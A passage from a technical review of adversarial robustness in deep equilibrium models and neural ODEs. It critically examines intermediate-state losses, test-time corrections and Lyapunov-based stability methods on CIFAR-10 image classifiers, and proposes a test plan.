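The correction lowered clean accuracy on the output-only networks, by 0.38 points with PGD-AT and 1.12 with TRADES, but raised it on the networks trained with the loss, by 1.70 and 1.25 points. This is probably because the correction depends on the head's predictions at steps 2, 4 and 6, which output-only training never scores. Lowering the entropy of those predictions may therefore push the image towards an arbitrary class. The loss trains the head on earlier states, so its predictions there should be a better guide. Consistent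 with this, Yang and colleagues found that the correction reduced entropy more in the TRADES network trained with the loss than in the output-only one.

With TRADES, combining the two methods gave the best robust accuracy of any DEQ in the paper, 51.50%, 1.17 points above the baseline. Clean accuracy was 3.97 points higher. The loss alone had lowered robust accuracy, so the gain must come from the correction, either directly or through its interaction with the loss. The correction added 4.08 points under PGD but only 1.86 under AutoAttack. The previous section's doubts about whether the attacks were properly adapted to the correction apply to both figures.

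With PGD-AT, the same combination gave the highest clean accuracy, 80.63%, and the lowest robust accuracy, 43.79%. Switching the correction off would have raised robust accuracy to 48.09%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the TRADES penalty suits their methods better, but do not otherwise explain the drop. This network's accuracy also varied widely with the attack, from 54.91% under ordinary PGD to 49.22% under the search over intermediate states and 43.79% under AutoAttack. Each stronger attack lowered accuracy by more than five further points, so an even stronger one might well lower it more.

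### A gain over conventional networks?

Yang and colleagues conclude that their methods "substantially increase the robustness of DEQ models" and outperform strong conventional networks. They also describe each method as an improvement on its own. The loss was an improvement with PGD-AT, but with TRADES it reduced worst-case accuracy.

The claim about conventional networks rests mainly on the TRADES results. A ResNet-18 trained with TRADES had 81.47% clean accuracy and 49.14% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The DEQ with both methods was 2.36 points more robust and 2.58 points less accurate on clean images. But the DEQ trained with TRADES alone was already 1.19 points more robust than the ResNet-18, though 6.55 points less accurate on clean images. Adding only the loss reduced the robustness lead to half a point and the clean accuracy gap to 3.83 points.

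A ResNet-18 trained with PGD-AT reached 82.52% clean accuracy and 48.51% robust accuracy. The DEQ trained with the loss alone scored lower on both. Compared with the ResNet-18, robust accuracy was 0.80 points higher for the DEQ with only the test-time correction and 4.72 points lower for the DEQ with both methods.

The comparison with the 2022 DEQ also needs care because the results table uses the DEQ's scores with the readout that averages all the states, whereas the 2023 networks predict from a single late state. The retrained baselines are the fairer reference, but they cover only one dataset and one model size. Yang and colleagues listed larger benchmarks as future work.

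Adversarial training reduced clean accuracy more in the output-only DEQs than in the ResNets. The normally trained DEQ in Yang and colleagues' 2022 experiments had 92.53% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy under ordinary PGD. The output-only DEQs had clean accuracy 14.64 points lower with PGD-AT and 17.61 points lower with TRADES. Bunzel gives 93.02% for an ordinary ResNet-18, and the two adversarially trained ResNets were 10.50 and 11.55 points below that.

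In Bunzel's comparisons between robust CIFAR-10 models and ordinary networks of similar architecture, the largest gap in clean accuracy was 15.76 points. The TRADES baseline for the DEQ has a gap of 17.61 points, so its clean accuracy is unusually poor. The intermediate-state loss recovered 2.72 of those points, which is a useful improvement, but it might do less for a DEQ with a better training recipe.

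### Why clean accuracy might rise

Constraining a network usually lowers its accuracy. *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* limits how far apart a single application of the block can push two states. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 93.73% with a loose limit of 14.43, 91.44% with a limit of 1.0, and 90.47% with a limit of 0.03.

The intermediate-state loss is less restrictive, because it trains the network to classify correctly at earlier steps and does not limit the block directly. An ordinary DEQ is often right early. In the normally trained DEQ, the head's accuracy was 38.81% after the first step, 82.62% after the second and 89.63% after the third, although the training loss was applied only to the output. Learning to classify from early states may therefore restrict such a network little. That would explain why the loss does not hurt clean accuracy, but not why it improves it.

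One possible explanation is a better-trained head. Output-only training most likely applies the loss to the state after the five unrolling steps, while the 2023 tests classify the state before those steps, so the head would be classifying states that were never trained on directly. A random draw trains the head on a wider range of states, including less settled ones. TRADES may benefit more than PGD-AT because it also has a clean-image term, which the random draw would spread over all the steps.

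The 2022 networks are some evidence against this, because their heads classified clean images better from some intermediate states than from the output, despite never having trained on those states. In the phantom-trained DEQ, clean accuracy was 79.57% at the third state and 78.03% at the output. In the DEQ with 50 solver steps, it was 86.98% at the best early state and only 73.51% at the output. One could test this in the 2023 networks by freezing the block of the output-only DEQ and retraining just its head on all eight states. If clean accuracy rose by as much as it did with the loss, the head would explain the increase.

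Another possible cause of the gain in clean accuracy is the randomness of the draw. Adversarial training runs for about 179 epochs after pretraining. Output-only training scores every image at the same depth throughout, while random draws score each image at each of the eight depths roughly 22 times. This variety could discourage the network from memorising the training images, which may matter more for these DEQs because they train without weight decay. Anil and colleagues' experiment with strings of bits gives this explanation some support, since training at random depths improved accuracy even on strings of the training length. Averaging all eight losses for every image would remove the randomness but still train the early states. If the clean gain then disappeared, randomness would be the likely cause.

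Training was also steadier with the loss, and a steadier run may end with better weights. But PGD-AT was less stable than TRADES and gained less clean accuracy. Yang and colleagues also kept the version of each network with the highest robust accuracy during training, which protects against a drop in accuracy at the end of an unsteady run. Several runs with different seeds would test this explanation. If it is right, the output-only networks should vary more from run to run, and the best of them should match the networks trained with the loss.

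The remaining possibility is that the loss moves the network along the usual trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. As argued earlier, the training attack probably targets the drawn state, so it would target the final prediction in only one draw out of eight. That amounts to milder adversarial training, which normally gives higher clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy, as happened with TRADES. The rise in boundary error in all four comparisons also fits this explanation.

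The intermediate-state loss made an unusually favourable trade, though, lowering robust accuracy by about a quarter of a point for each point of clean accuracy gained. When Zhang and colleagues varied the TRADES coefficient, the drop was about 2.5 points on average. Their average comes from a different network and covers a wide range of coefficients, and the drop may be much smaller at the robust end of that range. It may be smaller still for a DEQ whose penalties are too strong to begin with. The 2023 recipe uses a TRADES coefficient of 6, and the DEQ's baseline had given up more clean accuracy than any CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's architecture-matched comparison.

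Training DEQs with several TRADES coefficients, with and without the loss, would show whether the loss improves the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy or only does what a smaller coefficient could. Each set of networks traces a curve of clean against robust accuracy. The loss improves the trade-off if its curve is higher, but not if the two curves coincide. The same test works for PGD-AT, with the size of the training attack varied instead of the coefficient. Yang and colleagues report only one point on each curve, so their results can't distinguish these cases. A shift along the trade-off, from a baseline that was regularised too strongly, fits the TRADES results best.

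### Later work and current records

As of late 2026, no one appears to have published an independent replication of these results. Later research on DEQs cites the 2023 paper but has different aims. *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?* mentions it as an example of the additional techniques DEQs need to resist attack. *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Serialized Random Smoothing* (2024) pursues provable guarantees instead of a new training loss. The Lipschitz DEQs of 2026 are designed mainly for speed, and their CIFAR-10 results cover only clean images.

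Conventional networks score far higher than these DEQs. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests image classifiers with AutoAttack and records the results of any stronger attacks. Its top CIFAR-10 network in spring 2026, a very large WideResNet trained with 300 million additional synthetic images, had 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June. The highest AutoAttack score mentioned earlier, 75.28%, came from a modified version of the same network. An attack using BPDA, the stand-in gradient described in the previous section, reduced its robust accuracy to 73.10%, so RobustBench ranks it second.

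Networks closer to the DEQ's size make a fairer comparison. The best ResNet-18 on the leaderboard trained without additional or synthetic images has 85.71% clean and 52.48% robust accuracy. The DEQ with both of Yang and colleagues' methods trails it by 6.82 points on clean images and 0.98 points under attack. With 100 million synthetic images, a variant of ResNet-18 reaches 87.35% clean and 58.50% robust accuracy.

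None of the robust models on this leaderboard is a DEQ. The most similar is a large WideResNet with the stable neural ODE from the previous section added to it. Its robust accuracy is 64.20%, below the original network's 66.56%.

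## Testing whether the whole trajectory is constrained

Yang and colleagues describe the intermediate-state loss as regulating the network's entire run. Robust accuracy counts correct predictions, so it does not measure how far an attack moves the states that produce them.

If adversarial losses on intermediate states constrain the whole trajectory, clean and attacked states should stay closer together at every step than they do after output-only training. No step's prediction should be much easier to attack than the final step's. Both results should also hold under conditions absent from training, such as extra steps, a different solver or unfamiliar inputs. Published evidence supports the claim about distance for one pair of networks, but most of the rest is untested.

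### How far an attack moves the states

Yang and colleagues plotted the relative difference between the clean and attacked states at each step for two TRADES-trained networks, one trained with the loss and one without. The difference was smaller along the run in the network trained with the loss. A loss that scores only predictions therefore brought the states closer together as well. This is the best evidence for their claim, though they show no plot like this for PGD-AT.

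A relative difference can shrink for reasons unrelated to robustness. Suppose the clean state is 2 and the attacked state is 1.8, a difference of 10%. If the network adds 8 to both states and the head subtracts it again, the states become 10 and 9.8, which differ by 2%, but the predictions don't change. It is better to compare the difference with the typical distance between clean states of images from different classes, because this shows how far toward another class the attack has moved the state.

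The smaller differences also did not make the network more robust in the worst case. Yang and colleagues use the plot to explain an improvement in robustness, but under AutoAttack the network trained with the loss was 0.69 points less robust than the one trained without it. These results can both be true if the loss shrinks the typical difference but leaves more images so close to a decision boundary that even a small difference changes their classification.

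In the training curves discussed earlier, accuracy under ordinary PGD was higher with the loss for both recipes. With PGD-AT, this accuracy began to decline sooner as training continued, a form of overfitting that was not obvious with TRADES. The curves show that training on earlier states can help the last one, as expected when all the steps share weights, but they don't measure the earlier states themselves.

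The prediction entropies are harder to reconcile with a general calming of the run. For each of the 144 attacks, Yang and colleagues averaged the difference in entropy between the final predictions for clean and attacked images. Under the attack with the largest difference, attacked images had higher entropy by these amounts:

| Recipe | Output-only training | Intermediate-state loss |
|---|---|---|
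| PGD-AT | 0.2133 | 0.1337 |
| TRADES | 0.1368 | 0.1445 |

The loss reduced the largest difference by more than a third with PGD-AT but slightly increased it with TRADES, the recipe where the states had moved closer together. Across the attacks, the lowest share of images whose entropy rose also fell with PGD-AT, from 72.98% to 68.79%, and increased with TRADES, from 75.88% to 76.63%. Entropy depends on how the head scales its scores as well as on the state, so these figures don't refute the claim, but they don't support it for TRADES either.

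### Attacks that start from the middle

In the TRADES networks, the strongest attacks took their gradients from the third, fourth or fifth state. Yang and colleagues scored every attack on the prediction from the same late state, so their comparison shows which states give an attacker the best gradient for changing that late prediction. It doesn't establish that the middle of the run is still the weak point, because the third state's own prediction might be easier or harder to change.

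Attacking from the middle states is also only slightly more effective. For the network with both the loss and the test-time correction, the best attack from each state left accuracy between 55.18% (third state) and 55.68% (eighth state). The best attacks from the first four states unrolled them for 8, 7, 5 and 5 damped steps, so each computed its loss eight or nine steps into the run, close to the prediction it was meant to change.

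Another measure is how much further accuracy falls under the strongest of the 144 attacks than under ordinary PGD aimed at the last state. This gap, which the table gives in percentage points, should shrink if the loss makes all the states respond alike.

| Recipe | Output only | With the loss | With the test-time correction | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 1.10 | 2.87 | 1.39 | 5.69 |
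| TRADES | 1.46 | 1.57 | 2.33 | 0.91 |

The loss alone increased the extra damage by 0.11 points with TRADES and by 1.77 points with PGD-AT. The TRADES increase is only 11 test images and could easily be chance. The PGD-AT increase is harder to dismiss, although it comes from a single pair of training runs. Only the TRADES network with both methods did better than its baseline, but the same combination did worst with PGD-AT.

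Some of the extra damage comes from a better attack on the last state and doesn't involve intermediate states. In the TRADES network with both methods, accuracy was 56.09% under ordinary PGD, 55.68% under the best unrolled attack from the last state, and 55.18% under an unrolled attack from the third state. The better attack on the last state therefore accounts for 0.41 of the 0.91-point drop, or nearly half.

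A direct test would attack each state's own prediction. In 2022, Yang and colleagues did this for a network trained with a loss only on its output, and the third state's prediction was nearly 12 points less robust than the output. If an intermediate-state loss makes the early states more robust, it should narrow that gap, but the 2023 paper does not repeat the measurement.

The 2022 results also suggest that adversarial training itself can create differences between the states. In a DEQ without adversarial training, ordinary PGD aimed at the output reduced accuracy to 2% at the first state and to zero at the other seven. The early states appeared more robust than the output under the same attack only after adversarial training on the output alone.

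### Did the weak points disappear or move?

Yang and colleagues also tested each network on images designed to fool another. These are the results for the two TRADES networks without the test-time correction, with the lowest accuracy across all the attacks in each case:

| Network tested | Attacks made on the output-only network | Attacks made on the network with the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Output only | 50.46% | 56.66% |
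| With the loss | 60.00% | 51.10% |

Attacks made on the output-only network were much less effective against the network trained with the loss, and attacks made on the network trained with the loss were also less effective against the output-only network. The first result, the 60.00%, could be explained by the loss removing many weak points, but that would not explain the second. If the loss had only removed weak points, any that remained would also exist in the output-only network, and attacks that exploit them should work on both.

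Attacks transfer about equally well in both directions once clean accuracy is taken into account. Attacks generated on the old network lowered the new network's accuracy by 17.64 points from its clean level, and attacks generated on the new network lowered the old network's by 18.26 points. The simplest reading is that the networks have partly different weak points because training with the loss moved some of them.

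The loss may not have moved the weak points, however. Any two networks trained separately can have different weak points, even with the same recipe. The test-time correction, which doesn't change the weights, hardly affected transfer in the output-only network. Attacks made with the correction on left 50.73% accuracy when it was off, compared with 50.46% for attacks made without it. The experiment lacks a second output-only network trained from a different random seed. If attacks transferred just as poorly between two such networks, separate training alone could explain the poor transfer in the table.

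### Correct predictions from drifting states

A network can also give the right prediction at every step of training while an attack moves its states steadily further away. Here is an invented example. The state has two entries, u and v, and the input has two entries, x₁ and x₂:

u[t+1] = 0.5u[t] + x₁ − 10 · max(0, v[t] − 0.6)

v[t+1] = 0.9v[t] + x₂

Both entries start at zero. The head uses only u, and the prediction is right if u is positive. The clean input is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and the attacker raises x₂ to 0.1. The training loss covers the predictions at steps 1 to 8.

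| Step | u, clean | u, attacked | v, clean | v, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 8 | 1.99 | 1.99 | 0 | 0.57 |
| 12 | 2.00 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 14 | 2.00 | −0.33 | 0 | 0.77 |
| 16 | 2.00 | −1.38 | 0 | 0.81 |

The attack does not change u during the first nine steps, so neither output-only training nor an intermediate-state loss has anything to correct. Meanwhile v drifts. Once it passes 0.6, it starts to pull u down, and by step 14 the prediction is wrong. The problem would be visible by step 8 in a plot of the distance between the states, but not in a plot of accuracy at every training step.

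*Weak-Driven Learning* (2026) describes a related problem in ordinary training. Adding the same number to every class score leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so cross-entropy has no gradient in that direction. Noise in the optimiser can then make the average score drift, and the loss does not correct it. In the invented block, the attacker causes the drift rather than the optimiser, but the drift also leaves the loss unchanged.

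Measuring the block's Jacobian during training would not help here either. At every state in the first eight steps, clean or attacked, the Jacobian shrinks all differences by at least a tenth, so the block looks like a contraction. After v passes 0.6, a single step can enlarge a difference more than tenfold, yet the spectral radius (the size of the Jacobian's largest eigenvalue) is still 0.9. A spectral radius below 1 means that small disturbances near a fixed point eventually die out, but they may grow a great deal first.

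In 2022, Yang and colleagues tracked the spectral radius during output-only training. It stayed below or around 1 in the network trained with phantom gradients. In an unconverged network with a heavy Jacobian penalty, it rose far above 1 partway through training, while accuracy under ordinary PGD misleadingly remained above 60%. They did not publish this measurement for networks trained with the intermediate-state loss, and neither paper reports a contraction factor.

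### A test plan

A fair test starts with matched training runs, such as those in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026), which trained five pairs of looped transformers to follow paths through small graphs. One network in each pair had a loss at the eighth loop only, and the other also had the average of the losses at the first seven. Both networks in a pair started from the same weights and received the same training data in the same order.

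That design keeps the last loss at full weight. Yang and colleagues' random draw cuts its weight to one-eighth, so their comparison both adds a loss to the early states and weakens the one on the last state. Training a third DEQ with the full last loss plus the average of the others would separate these effects. All the networks should use the same Jacobian penalty, since that penalty constrains the block directly.

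With the networks trained, an evaluator could make these plots:

| Plot | Supports the claim if | Counts against it if |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between clean and attacked states at each step | The loss reduces it at every step, including in directions the head ignores | It shrinks only in directions the head uses |
| Disturbance carried over at each step, as a fraction of the previous distance | The loss lowers the fraction | The fraction stays the same |
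| Share of each step's correct predictions that survive attacks aimed at that step | All steps have similar shares | One step is far below the last, even with a new head |
| Distance and accuracy from step 1 to step 64 | Both level off | Either gets worse after step 8 |
| The same curves with other solvers and starting states | The advantage over output-only training remains | The advantage disappears |
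| Transfer of attacks between networks | Attacks on the new network fool the old one, but not the reverse | Transfer is equally poor both ways |

Each difference should be larger than the variation between seeds before it counts either way.

Ordinary attacks are not enough for the distance plot, because they look for changes that alter a prediction. The evaluator should also run PGD to maximize the distance itself, which would lead the attacker to x₂ in the invented example. If the head is linear, projecting the difference between the states onto the row space of its weight matrix gives the part that can affect the scores, and the remainder has no effect on them. If the head has several layers, its Jacobian can replace the matrix.

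The carried-over disturbance is what the loss is supposed to reduce, and it is easy to measure. At each step, apply the block to the attacked state and to the clean state, using the clean image both times:

r[t] = ‖f(z̃[t]; x) − f(z[t]; x)‖ / ‖z̃[t] − z[t]‖

A value of 0.8 means that one application of the block removes a fifth of the disturbance. The calculation also works for states found by Broyden's method, although it then measures how the block changes the disturbance, not how the solver's next step does. Averages can hide a few images with a large r[t], so the evaluator should plot the highest values too.

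Kuehn and Wöhrer link adversarial vulnerability in neural ODEs to the sensitivity of the whole map from input to output. For plain iteration, the corresponding quantity is the derivative D[t] of the state with respect to the image. An evaluator can compute it step by step with D[t+1] = J[t]·D[t] + ∂f/∂x, where J[t] is the block's Jacobian at step t. This derivative describes only very small changes, so it would miss the threshold in the invented example.

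The head can bias a comparison of the steps' predictions, because output-only training fits it to one depth while the random draw fits it to many. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) measured this effect in language models by rescaling the scores at each depth so that confidence matched accuracy as closely as possible. The rescaling alone accounted for 25.6% of the difference in loss between depths in a recurrent model trained at a fixed depth, but essentially none in Huginn, which was trained at varying depths. The output-only DEQ could therefore show worse losses and entropies at early steps even if its states were just as good.

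Rescaling does not change which class scores highest, so a test of accuracy needs a new head. In *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) faced a similar problem with the rules that decide when a looped transformer stops. They froze the networks, fitted new stopping rules to the existing states, and found that poor results came mainly from the states rather than the rules. For a DEQ, the evaluator would freeze the block, fit a new head at each step and attack the network again. If an early step is still weak, the problem is in its states.

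It is essential to run the same trained network for more steps than it was trained with. The 2022 comparison of solvers with 8, 18, 30 and 50 steps used a separately trained network for each, so it didn't test any network beyond its training length. There is some encouraging evidence from image generation, where a model in *Looped Diffusion Transformer* (2026), trained with four loops and a loss at every loop, kept its performance when run for up to eight. But the test didn't include attacks on the model's inputs, and good images don't show that its states had stopped drifting.

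Changing the solver tests whether the benefit comes from the block or from the particular intermediate guesses that Broyden's method makes. Plain damped iteration is the obvious alternative. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) leaves a systematic comparison of solvers to future work, even for looped models trained without attacks. To vary the starting state, the evaluator can follow Anil and colleagues and start each image from the end state of another. Comparing the scores for clean and attacked images would show whether an attack makes the end state depend more on the starting state.

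Yang and colleagues tested the network on images outside its training set, but these all came from CIFAR-10 and had the same 8/255 limit as the training images. A broader test would include a larger limit, a different norm and photographs from another dataset. Worse predictions at the early steps may be acceptable on harder images. Le and colleagues recommend choosing where to apply losses based on how the intermediate states will be used, and a weak prediction at step 2 matters little if the output is always taken from step 8. A distance that is still growing at step 8 matters more, because it may affect the output if the network runs for more steps.

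A small laboratory could do all of this. At the speeds Yang and colleagues report, training five pairs of TRADES networks would take about five and a half weeks on one graphics card of the type they used.

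## Constraining the dynamics directly

Several methods constrain the block itself, rather than penalising sampled predictions, so that states move closer together or towards the right class. Most come from control theory and were designed for neural ODEs, and only some also apply to DEQs. Depending on the method, the constraint holds at sampled states, only at the fixed point, or at every state the network could reach.

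### A loss that has to keep falling

Control engineers often prove that a system is stable by finding a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls along every run and reaches zero only at the target. For example, the difference between the temperature of a cooling cup of coffee and room temperature is a Lyapunov function. It falls at a rate proportional to its size, so it shrinks exponentially.

Jimenez Rodriguez, Ames and Yue (2022), in *LyaNet*, used the classification loss as the Lyapunov function of a neural ODE. For a state z and a true label y,

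V(z) = L(h(z), y)

where h is the readout head and L is cross-entropy. The block f(z; x) gives the state's rate of change, and the image x enters it at every moment, as in a DEQ. The condition on the block is

∇V(z) · f(z; x) + κV(z) ≤ 0

The first term is the rate at which V changes as the state moves, so V must fall at a rate of at least κ times its current value. If this holds throughout a run from time 0 to time 1, the loss at time t is at most e^(−κt) times the initial loss.

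If the network starts with equal probabilities for ten classes, V starts at 2.30. With κ = 2, the final loss is at most 0.31, which gives the right class a probability of at least 73%. Lowering κ to 1 raises the limit to 0.85 and reduces the guaranteed probability to 43%, so another class could still have a higher probability.

Training penalises violations of the condition:

max( 0, ∇V(z) · f(z; x) + κV(z) )

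If V is 2 and κ is 2, V should fall at a rate of 4. If it falls at a rate of 3, the penalty is 1. An early state can therefore give a wrong prediction without penalty, provided the network is correcting it fast enough. The intermediate-state loss penalises the wrong prediction itself, so it is less suited to problems like the large mazes described earlier.

The condition also limits what an attack can do. Let ε be the size of the attack, and suppose that changing the image by that much alters the rate of change of V by at most Lε. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues proved that the attacked run ends with

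V ≤ e^(−κ)·V(z(0)) + (Lε/κ)·(1 − e^(−κ))

and that the prediction is right if this is below log 2, because the right class then has a probability above one half. In the example with κ = 2, the guarantee holds as long as Lε is at most 0.88. The second term is a continuous-time relative of the contraction bound from earlier, with κ determining how much of the disturbance survives. For attacks of 8/255, L could be at most 28, but nothing in LyaNet's training keeps L small.

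### Which states to check

The proof requires the condition to hold at the states the attacked run visits, so enforcing it only along clean runs is not enough, even if the training loss reaches zero there.

One of LyaNet's two training algorithms handles this by sampling states at random from a region around the starting point, without running the network. The simplest region is a cube. In higher dimensions, the algorithm draws a distance from the centre and then a direction, so that more samples land near zero, where every run starts. 500 samples were enough for a state with 100 entries. Because there is no ODE to solve, the computer can process all the samples in parallel, and training is often faster than usual.

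If a state has hundreds of thousands of entries, random samples seldom land near the states that the network uses. For such networks, the other algorithm runs the network on the clean image, records the state at evenly spaced times and penalises

max( 0, V(z[j]) − (1 − κ)·V(z[j−1]) )

With κ = 0.5, the loss has to halve from each recorded state to the next. This version is closest to the intermediate-state loss because both use predictions from states the network visits.

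The table gives the CIFAR-10 results, converted from error rates. The attack was ten steps of PGD within 8/255, and the training used no attacked images.

| Network and training | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.27% | 23.56% |
| Small-state neural ODE, ordinary | 81.50% | 24.30% |
| Small-state neural ODE, LyaNet with random states | 82.78% | 41.03% |
| Large-state neural ODE, ordinary | 86.88% | 11.21% |
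| Large-state neural ODE, LyaNet along the run | 87.01% | 8.97% |

Neither version reduced clean accuracy. Under attack, the version that used random states gained almost 17 points, while the one that used states along the run lost slightly. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the steps along the run were too coarse. Another possible explanation, based on the proof, is that an attack moves the network to states where the condition was never checked during training. The two networks also differ in architecture, so the comparison can't establish the cause. On CIFAR-100, where the small state has 100 entries instead of ten, the gain with random states shrank to 1.7 points.

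The attack was clearly weak. A ResNet-18 trained only on clean images kept 23.56% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, when it would normally keep almost none. The neural ODE results may also be inflated, especially because adaptive solvers can make PGD less effective. The evidence that LyaNet changed the runs themselves is firmer. On 512 correctly classified CIFAR-100 images, the prediction loss fell much earlier in the run with LyaNet than with ordinary training, so stopping early did less harm.

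LyaNet's constraint still passes through the readout head. Its stability theory assumes that V grows as the state moves away from the target in any direction, and this assumption fails if the head ignores some directions. The small-state networks largely avoid this problem because their states have one entry per class. In a large DEQ, the condition would make the predictions converge but leave most directions of the state unconstrained.

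### Proving that no attack can cross the boundary

Random samples can miss a violation. Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues (2022), in *FI-ODE*, changed LyaNet so that they could check the condition everywhere it matters and prove robustness for individual images. (The lead author, Yujia Huang, is not the Huang of the 2020 study on obfuscated gradients.)

In FI-ODE, the state is itself a list of class probabilities, so no readout head can hide a drift. Every run starts with equal probabilities. At each moment, a small optimisation problem adjusts the rate of change so that the entries stay non-negative and add up to one. The Lyapunov function is

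V(z) = 1 − ( z_y − the largest other entry of z )

which is 0 when the network is certain of the right class and 1 when that class ties for the lead. The states where V = 1 form the decision boundary, and the starting state is one of them.

A run can't leave the region of correct answers without crossing its boundary. It is therefore enough to show that, at every boundary state, V falls fast enough to outweigh anything the attacker can do:

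∇V(z) · f(z; x) ≤ −ε · L_V · L_f

L_V limits how sensitive V is to the state, and L_f limits how sensitive the block is to the image. Huang and colleagues built the block from orthogonal layers, which preserve lengths, so L_f is 1. L_V is √2. With these values, V has to fall at a rate of at least 0.2 everywhere on the boundary to withstand an attack of total size 0.141. They also changed the sampling so that training begins with 512 states per image drawn from all possible lists of probabilities, then gradually shifts towards lists where the correct class has the highest probability.

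To certify an image, the program checks the condition on a grid of boundary states and then bounds how much it could change between grid points. With ten classes and probabilities in steps of 1/40, the grid has 41 million points. Computing the bounds from the sensitivity constants takes 2.8 seconds and certifies 33.46% of the CIFAR-10 test images. CROWN, a program that computes tighter bounds for neural networks, certifies 42.27% but takes 240 seconds. These times must be per image, because the grid has to be checked again for each one, so CROWN would need about four weeks for the 10,000 test images on one graphics card. Steps of 1/20 are too coarse to certify any images.

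Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network provably classifies correctly under every attack within the limit, here an ℓ2 norm of 0.141. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the image.

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone DEQ with a sensitivity bound | 66.66% | 50.51% | below 7.37% |
| Neural ODE without Lyapunov training | 69.05% | 56.94% | 16.81% |
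| LyaNet with limited sensitivity | 73.15% | 64.87% | 41.43% |
| LyaNet with the new sampling | 82.83% | 74.81% | 0% |
| FI-ODE, with both | 78.34% | 67.45% | 42.27% |

The monotone DEQ was tested only against PGD, while the neural ODEs were tested against AutoAttack. Limiting sensitivity accounts for almost all of the certified accuracy. The new sampling adds less than a percentage point to it but raises clean accuracy by more than five. The network that best withstood AutoAttack has no certified images, so certified accuracy can be far below measured robustness. Even with FI-ODE, a quarter of the test images withstood the attack but were not proven to withstand every attack.

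The attacks are also small. Changing every colour value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 size of 1.74, about twelve times the limit used here. FI-ODE's guarantee is the strongest of any neural ODE in this section, but it covers much weaker attacks than Yang and colleagues tested, and it came with lower clean accuracy. The grid grows rapidly with the number of classes, so the same certificate would be hard to compute for CIFAR-100.

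### Penalising growth early in the run

Kuehn and Wöhrer's penalty on finite-time Lyapunov exponents measures how strongly a run magnifies small changes to its input, without using the label or the head. For a run up to time t, the largest exponent is

λ(t) = (1/t) · log ‖∂z(t)/∂z(0)‖

In their networks the input is the starting state, so this is the sensitivity to the input. In a DEQ that starts from zero, the equivalent would be the derivative of the state with respect to the image.

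Kuehn and Wöhrer trained on 4,000 points in two interlocking crescents and added the average of max(λ(T₁), 0.05) to the loss. The penalty has no effect once the exponent λ(T₁) is below 0.05, so for T₁ = 2 the run can still magnify a small change by about 10%.

Penalising the whole run (up to time 10) hardly changed the classifications, while penalising only the early part (up to time 2) widened the band of uncertain predictions. This is probably because the largest exponents occur early, when the network straightens the curved border between the classes, while later steps mostly push the classes further apart. The early penalty also removed a ridge of high sensitivity near the centre, though the network still separated the classes. A second network, which used five sets of weights in turn, behaved similarly when the penalty covered the first six of ten time units.

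So constraining only the early part of the trajectory was more effective here than constraining all of it. If the intermediate-state loss draws all steps with equal probability, it may therefore spend much of the training on steps that have little influence on robustness. The partial penalty also takes less compute. The gradient of the exponent requires differentiating twice through the run, and the computation for this grows with the square of T₁, so stopping at time 2 takes about 4% of the computation for the full interval.

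However, the evidence is thin, because Kuehn and Wöhrer inferred the robustness gain from the wider band and lower exponents and did not attack the networks. The penalty also limits only the net growth of a disturbance between the start and T₁, and only at the training points. A disturbance could still grow and shrink again before T₁, or grow freely afterwards.

### Matching stable regions to classes

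A stable network can still misclassify an image. Luo, Zou and Huang (2025) argue in *Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness* that earlier methods lose accuracy because they impose stability on regions that don't match the classes. Their network, Zubov-Net, learns the regions together with the dynamics.

In Zubov-Net, each class i has a target point c_i and a learned function V_i that is zero at that point and increases away from it. The network rescales V_i to W_i = 1 − e^(−V_i), which lies between 0 and 1, and predicts the class with the smallest W_i. The Lyapunov functions therefore act as the classifier, whereas LyaNet derives its Lyapunov function from a separate head.

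The region of attraction of a target is the set of states from which the network ends up there. Zubov's theorem, from control theory, states that this region consists of exactly the states with W < 1 if, along every run inside it,

dW/dt = −Φ(z)·(1 − W)

where Φ is positive away from the target, along with some conditions on W's shape. Training penalises the squared difference between the two sides. A second penalty pushes the edge of each class's region away from the other targets.

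Zubov-Net measures the violation of the stability equation at ten states along each clean run. It then takes five gradient steps from each state to find nearby states where the violation is larger, and trains on those too. This adversarial search over states resembles the one in latent adversarial training, but it maximizes the violation of the stability equation rather than the prediction error. It also covers the neighbourhood of the run, whereas LyaNet's loss covers only states along the run.

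Luo and colleagues also derive a certified radius for each image, assuming that the equation holds exactly for every class. It can't hold exactly with the functions they use, so the radius is only a heuristic. Each V_i is finite at every state, so W_i never reaches 1 and every class's region covers the whole space. The equation would then require every state to approach all the targets at once, which is impossible for a state between two of them.

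On clean CIFAR-10 images, Zubov-Net's accuracy was 91.29%, close to the 91.45% of an ordinary neural ODE with the same ResNet-18 feature extractor. LyaNet reached 88.34% in the same setting. Under ten-step PGD at 8/255, Zubov-Net kept 59.94%, compared with 52.79% for the ordinary neural ODE and 55.23% for LyaNet. These figures seem to reconcile accuracy with robustness without adversarial training, but they show several of the warning signs listed earlier:

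- An ordinary ResNet-18 kept 52.48%, when it should have been close to zero.
- A one-step attack did more damage to Zubov-Net than ten-step PGD, leaving 56.83%.
- Doubling the limit to 16/255 lowered its accuracy under PGD by only 0.57 points, to 59.37%.
- Square, which uses no gradients, left 24.91% at that larger limit.

AutoAttack at 16/255 left 6.84% accuracy, compared with 4.32% for LyaNet. The ranking is the same as under the weaker attack, but the apparent robustness is gone. Luo and colleagues do not report AutoAttack results at 8/255, so their results cannot be compared directly with those for the DEQs that Yang and colleagues trained.

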